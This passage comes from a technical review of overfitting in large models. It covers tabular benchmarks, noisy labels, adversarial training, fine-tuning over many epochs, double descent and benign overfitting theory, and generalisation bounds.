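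The regularised network beat the same network without regularisation on 35 datasets and lost on five. It beat a network with tuned dropout alone on 30 and lost on eight. Against XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, it won on 26, lost on 12 and tied on two.

Some of the gains were very large. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 452 rows and 280 columns, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 38.0% without regularisation, 38.7% with dropout and 61.5% with the best combination of regularisation methods. XGBoost scored 48.8%. On a dataset of credit-card fraud, the unregularised network scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, and the regularised one scored 92.5%. The network trailed XGBoost by the most on a dataset called ldpa, where it scored 68.1% and XGBoost scored 99.0%. Another boosted-tree program scored only 68.9% there, so XGBoost's result may be a fluke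 of that dataset or the settings used.

Better countermeasures clearly solved the problem in this experiment. But Kadra and colleagues never varied the network's size, so a smaller network with an equally thorough search might have done as well. They also used a single split of each dataset into training and test data, which makes the narrow wins and losses unreliable.

Direct tests of network size are less common on tabular data. *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction* (2026) includes one, using survey data from Bangladesh. It measured the probability that a network ranks a child who died as being at higher risk than a child who survived. With hidden layers of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 units, this probability was 0.732, 0.734, 0.734, 0.732 and 0.730. The widest network did worst, but the differences are so small that the choice of width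 hardly matters. Dropout raised the probability from 0.729 to at most 0.735, while changing how the data were split into training and test sets shifted it by 0.09 to 0.11.

Dropout also generally helped in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which tested three kinds of network on a medical dataset with 295 patients and 4,912 features. The best dropout rate depended on the network and on the measure used to choose the settings.

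### Trees, tuned networks and pretrained models

Earlier comparisons of trees and networks often disagreed because they tuned the two unequally or used few datasets. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (2023) found that on about a third of datasets, lightly tuning one good model improved results more than choosing between trees and networks.

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting the rest for faults such as duplication, data leaks or having no real prediction task. They tried up to 201 settings for each tunable model. When they used only the best setting, a boosted-tree program called CatBoost ranked first. When they averaged the predictions from several settings, the top three were two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, and another tree program, LightGBM. The winner therefore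 depended on whether the benchmark allowed such ensembles, a standard countermeasure against overfitting.

A third kind of model, the tabular foundation model, has since outperformed both. It is a network pretrained on a huge number of other tables, often synthetic ones. To make predictions for a new table, it takes the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the remaining rows without changing its weights, so it can't overfit a small table by training on it for too long.

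Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on the company's own model of that name, gives new ratings on the same 51 datasets. They use the Elo system from chess, in which a model rated d points higher than another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons.

| Model | Type | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained network | 1866 | – | – |
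| RealMLP | Ordinary network | 1217 | 1401 | 1474 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1178 | 1362 | 1404 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1355 | 1382 | 1394 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1203 | 1329 | 1352 |

RealMLP leads LightGBM by 70 points, which implies that it wins about 60% of the time. TabPFN-3.5 leads RealMLP by 392 points and should win about 90% of the time. It also takes about 2 seconds to prepare per 1,000 training rows, compared with almost 3,000 seconds for tuning RealMLP. At default settings, RealMLP is well behind CatBoost, so a user who can't tune the models would do better with CatBoost.

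That probably explains part of why Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *OmniTabBench*. They compared models at default settings on 3,030 datasets and found that none dominated. They also used an older version of TabPFN, which could handle only 1,815 of the datasets, and selected the datasets largely with a language model and automatic rules.

*Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets with up to a million training rows. Pretrained models were significantly better than everything else on half the datasets and at least matched the best alternative on another 20%. They did badly on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the model has to predict for a group, such as a hospital or country, that is absent from the training data. Tables with a time order or many columns also seemed difficult, mostly because they tended to be large.

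Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 now ranks first overall on this benchmark. Tuned ensembles of ordinary networks still lead on large, grouped and time-ordered data, although the gap on grouped and time-ordered data disappears without tables of more than 100,000 rows. Part of the improvement on grouped data may come from a change in the test, because in some datasets Prior Labs gave its models each row's group. Several of the researchers behind both benchmarks work for Prior Labs or helped build competing models.

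An independent test by Polas (2026), *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn*, found smaller gains. It used five datasets to predict which telephone customers would leave, and estimated the profit from offering incentives to those most at risk. The estimated profit with TabPFN-3.5 was 1.9% higher than with the best tuned trees on one dataset and 7.6% higher on another. On a third it was 14.3% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and on the two fictional datasets no pretrained model differed significantly from the trees. Polas also repeated an earlier study's comparison, which had used untuned trees, and found that tuning them removed about a third of the pretrained model's reported lead.

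For a table with fewer than 100,000 rows, the best remedy is now usually to switch to a pretrained model such as TabPFN-3.5. This model is also a large network, with 220 million parameters, and differs from RealMLP mainly in the data it was trained on before being applied to the user's table. The practical claim for large networks holds only weakly on tables, where a large network trained only on the user's table, with good tuning and ensembling, does about as well as boosted trees or slightly better. These benchmarks compare model families, so they provide little evidence about whether a smaller network would have done equally well.

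### Learning from wrong labels

When some labels are wrong at random, a network usually learns the correct pattern first and the errors later. The reason is visible in the gradient of the usual classification loss. If the network gives class c a probability p_c, the loss for one example pushes the score for that class up by an amount proportional to

$$y_c - p_c$$

where y_c is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others. Suppose a dataset with ten classes contains 100 similar photographs of cats, of which 80 have the label "cat" and the other 20 have wrong labels spread evenly over the remaining classes. At the start, every probability is 0.1. Added over the 100 photographs, the push on the "cat" score is 80 − 10 = 70, while the push on each other score is about 2.2 − 10 = −7.8. Features that the photographs share therefore move all of them towards "cat", including the 20 with wrong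 labels.

This continues until the network gives "cat" a probability of about 0.8. The pushes on the shared features then cancel out, but each mislabelled photograph still exerts a push of 0.98 towards its wrong label. The network can lower its loss further only by memorising individual photographs from the details that distinguish them. If training stops before this memorisation begins, the network classifies all 100 photographs correctly, even though a fifth of the labels are wrong.

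The two stages are less distinct in real training, but the account fits what Nakkiran and colleagues found. The medium-sized networks they trained on data with some wrong labels did best with early stopping.

Early stopping can work even if the validation labels contain the same kind of errors. Let a be the network's true accuracy, ρ the share of wrong labels and k the number of classes. If the errors are spread evenly, the expected accuracy on the noisy validation labels is

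$$a(1-\rho) + (1-a)\frac{\rho}{k-1}$$

With ten classes and 20% wrong labels, a network with a true accuracy of 90% appears to score 72.2%, and one with 80% appears to score 64.4%. Both figures are too low but in the right order, so the engineer can still pick the better stopping point if the validation set is large enough.

Augmentation gives less protection and mainly slows memorisation, because a mirrored copy of a mislabelled photograph has the same wrong label. Mixup should do more, because it blends the photograph with a different image each time, so the network never trains on the same input and target twice. Ordinary weight decay and dropout are weak defences on their own, since they did not stop Inception from fitting most of the random ImageNet labels.

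All of this depends on the label errors being random. If annotators label 60 out of 100 huskies as wolves, the features huskies share will predict the label "wolf". The network learns this mistake first, and neither early stopping nor augmentation will correct it, so the labels need to be improved. A smaller network can't fix such errors either, though it may help with random ones when data are very scarce, as it did for Geman and colleagues.

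### Adversarial training

An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. The change is often too small for a person to notice, such as at most 8 steps in each colour value on a scale of 0 to 255. The standard defence is adversarial training, which looks for the most damaging change to each training image and trains on the result:

$$\min_w \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

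Here δ is the change, ε is the largest change allowed to any one colour value, and ℓ is the loss. Finding the worst δ exactly would take too long, so the program usually starts from a random change and takes about ten small steps that increase the loss. Robust error is the share of images that the network misclassifies under such an attack.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training overfits badly. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. On ImageNet, with pixel values changed by up to 4 steps on the 0–255 scale, robust test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. The same happened on two other datasets and with other learning-rate schedules.

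They then tried the usual countermeasures on an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, tuning the strength of each. The table gives robust test error in per cent. The first figure for early stopping is for the copy of the network they chose using 1,000 validation images.

| Countermeasure | Error of final network | Lowest error during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| L1 penalty | 53.0 | 48.6 |
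| L2 penalty | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| Cutout (hiding a patch of each image) | 48.8 | 46.7 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| Extra images labelled by another classifier | 47.1 | 40.2 |

None of the other methods beat early stopping when the network was trained to the end. Penalties and image alterations strong enough to prevent the late rise in error also made the network underfit. Combining them with early stopping lowered the error by at most 0.4 points. Adding 500,000 extra images helped more, cutting the error to 40.2%, but only with early stopping.

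Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES, a newer training method, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, well below the published results for ordinary adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that this figure came from a copy of the network saved partway through training, and that the error was 50.6% when TRADES ran to the end. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping had a robust error of 42.3% on the same network and attack.

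A smaller network would have had a higher robust error. When Rice and colleagues varied the width, both the lowest robust error during training and the error at the end eventually fell as the network grew, although even the widest networks overfitted late in training. Longer training and greater width both let a network fit its data more closely, but only longer training did harm here. This is good evidence for the practical claim in a setting where overfitting is severe, provided that early stopping counts as one of the countermeasures.

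Later work mostly built on the gain from extra data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained on images from a diffusion model and used no outside dataset. Robust accuracy reached 70.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, 4.6 and 8.0 points above the previous records. These figures come from a public benchmark with its own tests, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table. Because the generated images add no new photographs, the method is as much augmentation as a source of data.

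*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports a further improvement from also training the classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model. However, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still treats robust overfitting as an open problem, and shows that it is much milder when the allowed changes are limited to 2 steps instead of 8. Some researchers trace robust overfitting to a form of label noise, which would fit the success of early stopping in both settings.

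### Fine-tuning for many epochs on few examples

Muennighoff and colleagues found that in pretraining, repeated text is almost as useful as new text for the first few epochs, after which repeats add little. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. One would expect repetition to do harm quickly there, because a model with billions of parameters can easily memorise a few hundred examples.

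Fine-tuning can sometimes tolerate far more repetition. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Olmo3-7B, an open language model, on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. It compared many epochs on 200 examples with one epoch on a larger set, keeping the number of training updates equal, so 16 epochs on 200 examples would be compared with one epoch on 3,200. Repetition gave much better reasoning accuracy and a better balance between learning the new task and retaining old abilities. After 16 epochs, the model had memorised its examples almost perfectly, whether there were 200 or 3,200.

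Part of the gain seems to come from the model learning when to stop. With more epochs, it more often finished its reasoning and gave an answer before it ran out of space. If the pretrained model already has most of the skills it needs, a few examples may be enough to teach it how to use them, and memorising those examples does little harm. That would also explain why more examples helped less than more repetition.

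*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that the loss on new text from the target subject began to rise after about 64 repetitions, and that this limit was similar for every subject tested. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the fine-tuning data also greatly reduced forgetting.

*PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports the opposite. The developers fine-tuned one model for five epochs on instructions and sample answers, and measured how many words and word pairs its responses shared with reference answers. The overlap in single words peaked at the second epoch and the overlap in word pairs at the third. Both then fell sharply, and the developers limited later fine-tuning to two or three epochs. They also trained a smaller model for 200 epochs, with only modest results on their benchmarks.

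The studies used different models, data, learning rates and measures of success, so it is hard to say why the limits differ so much. For example, scoring by overlap with a reference answer penalises a good response that uses different words, whereas a reasoning test mainly checks the final answer. None of the three studies included a matched comparison with a smaller model, so they can't show whether one would have overfitted less. The safest approach is to save a copy of the model after each epoch and choose among the copies with a test that resembles the real task. Stopping when validation loss rises may end training too early, because the model can still be getting better at the task.

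## Mathematical models of fitting noise without losing accuracy

Linear regression is simple enough that mathematicians can calculate an oversized model's error exactly and work out when fitting noise does harm. In this section, a model has p weights and learns from n examples. An example's label is the sum of its p features, each multiplied by its true weight, plus random noise.

### The smallest exact fit

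With more weights than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent started from zero can only reach combinations of the training inputs, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, and only one such combination fits. Call it ŵ. Any other exact fit is ŵ + u, where u changes none of the predictions on the training data. That makes u perpendicular to every training input, and so to ŵ. By Pythagoras's theorem,

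$$\lVert \hat w+u\rVert^2 = \lVert \hat w\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2$$

so every other exact fit is longer. For example, suppose the only training example has features (1, 2) and label 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it, with squared lengths of 25, 10 and 5. Gradient descent from zero moves only along the direction (1, 2), so it ends at the shortest of these.

Statisticians call ŵ the minimum-norm fit. It is also the solution that an L2 penalty approaches as its strength falls to zero.

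### The error before and after the peak

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the error of this fit when n and p are both large. In their simplest case the features are independent and all have the same variance, 1, so none is more informative than another. Let g = p/n be the number of parameters per example, r² the sum of the squared true weights (the strength of the signal), and v the variance of the noise. The average squared difference between the prediction and the true, noiseless value is

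$$\text{error} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{vg}{1-g} & g<1\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1g\right)+\dfrac{v}{g-1} & g>1 \end{cases}$$

Below g = 1 there is no bias, and all the error comes from noise. Above g = 1, the term with r² is the squared bias. The fitted weights must lie in the n directions that the training inputs span, and n random directions out of p capture on average a fraction n/p of the squared length of the true weights. The model misses the remaining fraction, 1 − n/p = 1 − 1/g.

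The noise term is largest near g = 1, where the data are barely enough to determine the weights. The training inputs then hardly vary in some direction, so matching even a little noise along it takes a very large weight. With many more weights than examples, the fit can spread the same noise across all the weights in small amounts, so the term shrinks again.

Taking r² = 1 and v = 0.25 gives these errors:

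| Parameters per example, g | Squared bias | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

This two-line formula produces double descent without a neural network. But the error in the second descent never falls below the small model's. It reaches a minimum of 0.75 at g = 2, then rises towards 1, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

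### What must change for the large model to win

Each row of that table is a separate problem in which the signal lies in exactly the features the model has. The small model therefore has every relevant feature, while the large one has more weights to estimate from the same number of examples. In practice, small models usually lack some relevant features.

Hastie and colleagues extended the formula to models that use only some of the relevant features. The missing features then act as extra noise. Suppose the full problem has twice as many features as training examples, all equally useful, with the same r² and v as before, and a smaller model uses a random selection of them. At g = 0.5, the model's features carry a quarter of the signal and its error is 1.75. The error peaks near g = 1, then falls to 0.75 when the model has every feature. A model with no features would have an error of 1,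 so the largest model is now the most accurate, even though it fits all the noise in its training labels.

*Double Descent* (2024) describes double descent as a matter of underfitting, because the second fall in error comes from adding features that the smaller models needed. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) analyses cases where features are plentiful but individually too weak to choose between, which is common in machine learning. It contrasts these with cases where "prescient" models add the most useful features first, as a scientist with good prior knowledge might.

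A large model can also outperform a smaller one when its features are all noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. For example, thousands of pixels might depend mainly on the position and lighting of one object. Each new feature adds information about the same hidden variables, and the noise in the measurements averages out. Hastie and colleagues found that the error in such a model keeps falling as g rises above 1, and is lowest when the number of features per example is unlimited. This resembles the behaviour of real networks more closely than the first table does.

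### Removing the peak with a tuned penalty

The models so far include no countermeasure against overfitting. Adding an L2 penalty gives ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a‖w‖². In the first problem, the best penalty strength is a = pv/r², the noise variance divided by the average squared true weight. The table applies the formulas from Hastie's group to both problems.

| g | First problem, no penalty | First problem, best penalty | Hidden features, no penalty | Hidden features, best penalty |
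|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 1.75 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 0.35 | 7.75 | 0.86 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.43 | 7.50 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 | – | – |

The penalty removes the peak in both problems because it limits the weights in directions where the training data hardly vary. In the first problem, the tuned error still rises with g, but only because each row is a harder problem than the one before. In the second, only the model grows, and a larger model always does better.

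*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that when each model uses the best penalty, a larger model is never worse on average than a smaller one, provided the features are independent, normally distributed and of equal variance, and each model is fitted to a random projection of them. The result holds for every sample size and every set of true weights. It proves the practical claim, but only for a very simple model.

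They also tested five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. With little or no weight decay, test error peaked at an intermediate width, but with the best decay for each width, it fell almost steadily as the networks widened. No single decay was best at every width. An engineer doesn't know r² or v, but Hastie and colleagues showed that choosing the penalty by cross-validation gives the same error as the best penalty in the large-sample limit.

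The theorem depends on the small models capturing a random part of the signal. If the model instead takes the most useful features first, it might capture a share 1 − (1 + g)⁻² of the signal. With r² = 1, v = 0.25 and the L2 penalty at its ideal strength, the error is then 0.70 at g = 0.5, 0.66 at g = 1, 0.72 at g = 2 and 0.92 at g = 10, so the large model does clearly worse. As in Bishop's polynomial example, the L2 penalty treats the useful early features and the nearly useless late ones alike, so a "well-chosen" countermeasure has to be the right kind as well as the right strength.

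Nakkiran and colleagues give a similar warning about extra data. In their counterexample, 98% of examples have only the first feature, always with the label 1, and the rest have only the second feature, with a label of +20 or −20 at random. The noisy feature needs a strong penalty and the clean one needs almost none, but the same penalty strength applies to both. Even with the best penalty strength, the model does slightly worse when trained on two examples than on one.

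### Hiding noise in unimportant directions

In the model with hidden variables, Hastie and colleagues found that the best penalty at large g was zero, even though the labels were noisy. This was because the noise in the features already regularised the fit.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens. They let the features have different variances. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the variances along the data's main directions, in decreasing order, and define two effective ranks for the directions after the first k:

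$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}s_i}{s_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}s_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}s_i^2}$$

(These r's are unrelated to the signal strength r².) Both equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n. This divides the directions into k* important ones and a long tail of unimportant ones. With the largest variance set to 1, overfitting is benign if, as n grows,

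$$\frac{r_0}{n}\to 0,\qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to 0,\qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\to 0$$

The total variance must be small compared with the number of examples, the important directions must be few, and the unimportant directions must far outnumber the examples, with none of them dominating. Up to constant factors, the noise adds v(k*/n + n/R_{k*}) to the error.

With 1,000 examples, 10 directions of variance 1 and a million of variance 0.0001, r₀/n is 0.11, k*/n is 0.01 and n/R_{k*} is 0.001. The model fits every noisy label exactly, yet the noise adds only about 1% of its variance to the error on new data. If the same total variance were spread over only 2,000 weak directions, n/R_{k*} would be at least 0.5 and the noise would seriously increase that error.

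The million weak features absorb the noise. Each training example has a nearly unique combination of them, so the model can fit that example's noisy label without affecting its predictions for the others. A new example has a different combination, so these adjustments almost cancel out in its prediction. In the formula for the fit, the weak features add about 10⁶ × 0.0001 = 100 to each example's squared length and almost nothing to the overlap between examples. This has the same effect on the ten strong directions as an L2 penalty with a = 100, which keeps 1,000/(1,000 + 100), or 91%, of the signal in each. The model has no explicit penalty, so this effect comes from the shape of the data and the bias toward small weights.

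*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) adds that under these conditions the exact fit is nearly as good as the best-tuned ridge fit, even when neither can learn the true function. "Benign" here means only that fitting the noise adds little error, so a model that overfits benignly may still predict poorly.

Benign overfitting needs a very particular pattern of variances if the number of directions is infinite and their variances stay fixed as examples accumulate. For example, if the kth variance is proportional to 1/k^α, with a logarithmic correction, overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and the correction is large enough to keep the sum of the variances finite. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. A small amount of equal noise in every feature can then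 be enough to meet them.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, doubted that ordinary neural networks meet those conditions. They classified learning methods by what happens to the error on a fixed task as the number of examples grows without limit.

| Type | Error with unlimited noisy data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
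| Benign | Approaches the lowest possible | Networks with early stopping, kernel regression with a penalty |
| Tempered | Levels off above the lowest possible | Networks trained to fit every example, nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit, or matches guessing | Polynomials with one coefficient per example, regression at the double descent peak |

The nearest-neighbour method copies the label of the most similar training example. If 20% of the labels in a clear-cut two-class problem are wrong at random, it gets about 20% of new cases wrong, however many examples it has. Taking a majority vote among several neighbours, whose number grows slowly with the training set, avoids this loss of accuracy because the wrong labels are outvoted.

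Kernel regression is linear regression on a large, often infinite, set of fixed features, which the user specifies through a measure of similarity between inputs. Mallinar and colleagues found that if the k-th largest feature variance is proportional to 1/k^α, with α above 1, an exact fit adds (α − 1)v to the error, where v is the noise variance. At α = 1.5 the added error is half the noise variance, and more data will not reduce it. The added error vanishes as α approaches 1, which matches Bartlett's borderline case. Kernels that approximate very wide networks are tempered, while the popular Gaussian kernel is catastrophic.

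A wide residual network was trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), with some labels flipped, until it fitted every label. It made more errors on new images when more labels were flipped. With extra training data, these errors levelled off above zero. On a two-class version of MNIST, a fully connected network was tempered when it fitted every example but benign when training stopped after one epoch.

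These classifications are extrapolations, because no experiment can use unlimited data. They still support the explanatory claim for noisy labels, since one countermeasure, early stopping, moved the same network from one type to the other. They also don't contradict Bartlett's theorem, whose conditions are easiest to meet when the number of directions grows faster than the number of examples. For some kernels the extra error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of input dimensions, so tempered overfitting on large images could look almost benign.

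### Margins in classification

Classifiers usually minimise a loss that never reaches zero, so the minimum-norm argument doesn't apply directly. For two classes with labels y = ±1, the usual loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)), so the weights of a linear model grow without limit once it classifies every example correctly.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights still converges to the one whose boundary has the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. When the weights are large, each example's contribution to the gradient scales roughly as e^(−y w·x). Suppose two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary and the weight vector has length 10. The nearer one contributes about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as much, so training consists almost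 entirely of moving the boundary away from the nearest examples.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says maximum margin plays the same role in classification as minimum norm does in regression, since each selects one perfect fit from infinitely many. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that the result doesn't depend on the starting weights, or on the step size if it is small enough.

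The convergence is extremely slow. The length of the weights grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the length reached after 1,000 steps doubles only after about a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence explains why it can help to keep training after the training error reaches zero, even while the validation loss rises. Peleg and Hein's guessed networks, which improved with further training, fit this account.

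Later theory applies to some real networks. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) lists results for networks with one hidden layer and for deep networks whose output scales in a simple way when all their weights grow together. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li found that margins kept growing after the training error reached zero on MNIST and CIFAR, as the theory predicts. The guarantee is weaker for deep networks, because training may settle on a solution that doesn't have the largest possible margin.

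A large margin is not always desirable. Hastie and colleagues point out that support vector machines, older classifiers that maximise the margin directly, do well when the classes separate cleanly but need a tuned penalty when they overlap. Double descent also occurs in linear classification. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) derives error curves for two-class problems in which extra features contribute equally or with diminishing returns.

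### Learning a rule and its exceptions

In all these results, memorising noise is at best harmless, but some tasks require memorisation. To form the past tense of English verbs, a model needs both the rule that gives "jumped" and the exception "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) built a solvable model of such tasks in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. A simple linear rule labels most training examples +1 or −1. The remaining fraction ε, the facts, get random labels instead. The researchers measure the learner's errors in applying the rule to new inputs and in recalling the facts.

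During training, the facts look exactly like label noise. The only difference is that recalling them now counts as success, which separates models that would otherwise seem equally good. A linear model has to trade learning the rule against recalling the facts, because if it learns the rule perfectly, it gets half of the facts wrong.

Kernel regression can do both. In high dimensions, two unrelated inputs are almost perpendicular, and the theory then depends on only two numbers. One, μ₁², is the strength of the linear part of the kernel, which learns the rule. The other, μ⋆², is the strength of the nonlinear part. That part is close to zero between two different examples but not between an example and itself, so it can store each example's label separately. Like Bartlett's weak directions, it also acts as a penalty on the linear part. If a is the strength of the explicit penalty, the rule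 error under squared loss is lowest when

$$a+\mu_\star^2=\mu_1^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right)$$

With 10% facts, the right-hand side is 0.94μ₁². If the nonlinear part is weaker than this, an explicit penalty has to make up the difference, and the model fails to recall some facts. If it is stronger, the model recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. If the two sides match with a = 0, the model recalls every fact and applies the rule as accurately as any tuned model of this kind. With about 2.2 examples per input dimension, its rule error is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method.

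Spare capacity makes this possible. Farné and colleagues also analysed networks with a random, fixed hidden layer, and found that wider networks were better at both learning the rule and recalling the facts. Perfect recall was possible only above a certain width. A countermeasure that prevented all memorisation would therefore harm a model's performance on such a task.

The kernel models learn inefficiently, though. As the number of examples n grows, their rule error falls in proportion to 1/√n, while the best possible error falls in proportion to 1/n. With 100 times as much data, their error would therefore fall by a factor of 10 instead of 100. Farné's group proved this for squared loss and found nearly the same rate numerically for the loss used in support vector machines. They don't know whether any network can reach the faster rate and still remember the facts.

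### Fixed features and learned ones

Apart from some of the margin results, this theory describes models whose features stay fixed while training changes only the weights on them. The usual bridge to neural networks is a linear approximation. If training moves the weights θ only slightly from their starting values θ₀, then

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

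which is linear regression on a fixed set of features, the gradients at the start. This can be accurate for extremely wide networks with suitably scaled weights. Even then, Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorem doesn't apply directly, because it needs features built from independent components and these gradients are not.

In the linear theory, the data determine before training which directions are important and how many weak ones can absorb the noise. Ordinary networks change their features a great deal during training and partly create these directions themselves, so nobody can check Bartlett's conditions in advance. Hastie and colleagues acknowledge that learning the features could significantly change how an exact fit behaves.

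These models also assume that the noise is random and independent of the input. Systematic errors, such as huskies labelled as wolves, follow the important directions, so spare capacity cannot keep them from affecting predictions.

An experiment by Farné and colleagues suggests how learned features affect the conflict between learning a rule and memorising facts. They trained on 6,144 CIFAR-10 images, where the rule was to tell cats from dogs and the facts were random labels on 1,228 cars. They froze each network's features and refitted only its output weights, with L2 penalties of different strengths. With random, untrained features, the model that was most accurate on new cats and dogs got a substantial share of the car labels wrong. Features from a trained two-layer network reduced this conflict. With features from a four-layer network of about the same number of parameters, the most accurate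 model still reproduced every car label.

The researchers trained those features without weight decay, so explicit penalties on the weights can't have produced them. The experiment doesn't establish that depth was responsible, and no theory yet explains how training finds such features.

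## Generalisation bounds for large networks

The theory of linear models gives exact errors, but only for data with a known structure. A generalisation bound is less precise and covers far more kinds of data. It usually assumes only that all the examples come independently from the same source, and it sets a ceiling on the error:

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \text{gap}$$

A generalisation bound puts a ceiling on the true error, which is the long-run error on new examples. The ceiling is the training error plus a gap that grows with some measure of complexity and shrinks as n, the number of training examples, increases. The bound can fail if the training set is unrepresentative, but the probability of failure is at most δ, which the user chooses and often sets at 0.05. Researchers call a bound vacuous if its ceiling is no lower than the error from guessing, which is 90%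 for ten equally common classes.

An engineer who only wants a guarantee can get a better one from held-out data. If 10,000 test images were not used to choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error at most 1.2 percentage points above the test error, with 95% confidence. Bounds computed from the training data still matter because, if such a bound is close to the true error, the complexity measure it uses may help to explain why the network generalises.

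### Bounds that cover every function at once

The older bounds hold for every function a network could represent, an approach known as uniform convergence. Wilson summarises the bound on the gap between training and test error as being of the order of √(v ln n / n), where v is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples. A network that can fit any labels on those examples has a VC dimension of at least n, so the bound is at least of the order of √(ln n), which is more than 3 for 50,000 examples.

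Rademacher complexity measures the ability to fit noise directly. Give each training input x_i a random label σ_i of +1 or −1, find the function h that agrees with these labels best, and average over many random labellings:

$$\mathcal R = E_\sigma\Big[\max_h \frac1n\sum_i \sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big]$$

If the best function matches 60% of the random labels, the average product is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it matches all of them, the complexity is 1, and the bound allows a gap at least that large. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that ordinary image networks can memorise random labels, so for such networks both kinds of bound allow an error of 100%. This holds even when the labels are real and the network predicts well, because the bounds depend on what the network could have learned.

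### Bounds based on the size of the weights

In 1998 Peter Bartlett, later one of the mathematicians behind the benign overfitting theorem, proved that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. Take a network with k inputs and one hidden layer, in which the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most A. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, his gap is

$$A^3\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}$$

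The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units. However, its training error also counts examples that the network classifies correctly only by a narrow margin. Doubling A makes the gap eight times as large, and reducing the gap to its earlier size then takes 64 times as many examples. Because weight decay and early stopping both keep weights small, the result gave some early theoretical support to the claim that these countermeasures explain generalisation.

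Later researchers derived similar bounds for deep networks. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some of these grow with more training data, even as test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on different numbers of MNIST digits, stopping when a network classified 99% of its training images by a wide margin. By their fitted rates, ten times as many images cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but made the bounds about 4.8 times as large. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values with more data, which outweighed the division by √n. These networks trained on one image at a time, and the bounds scaled better with the number of images when batches were larger.

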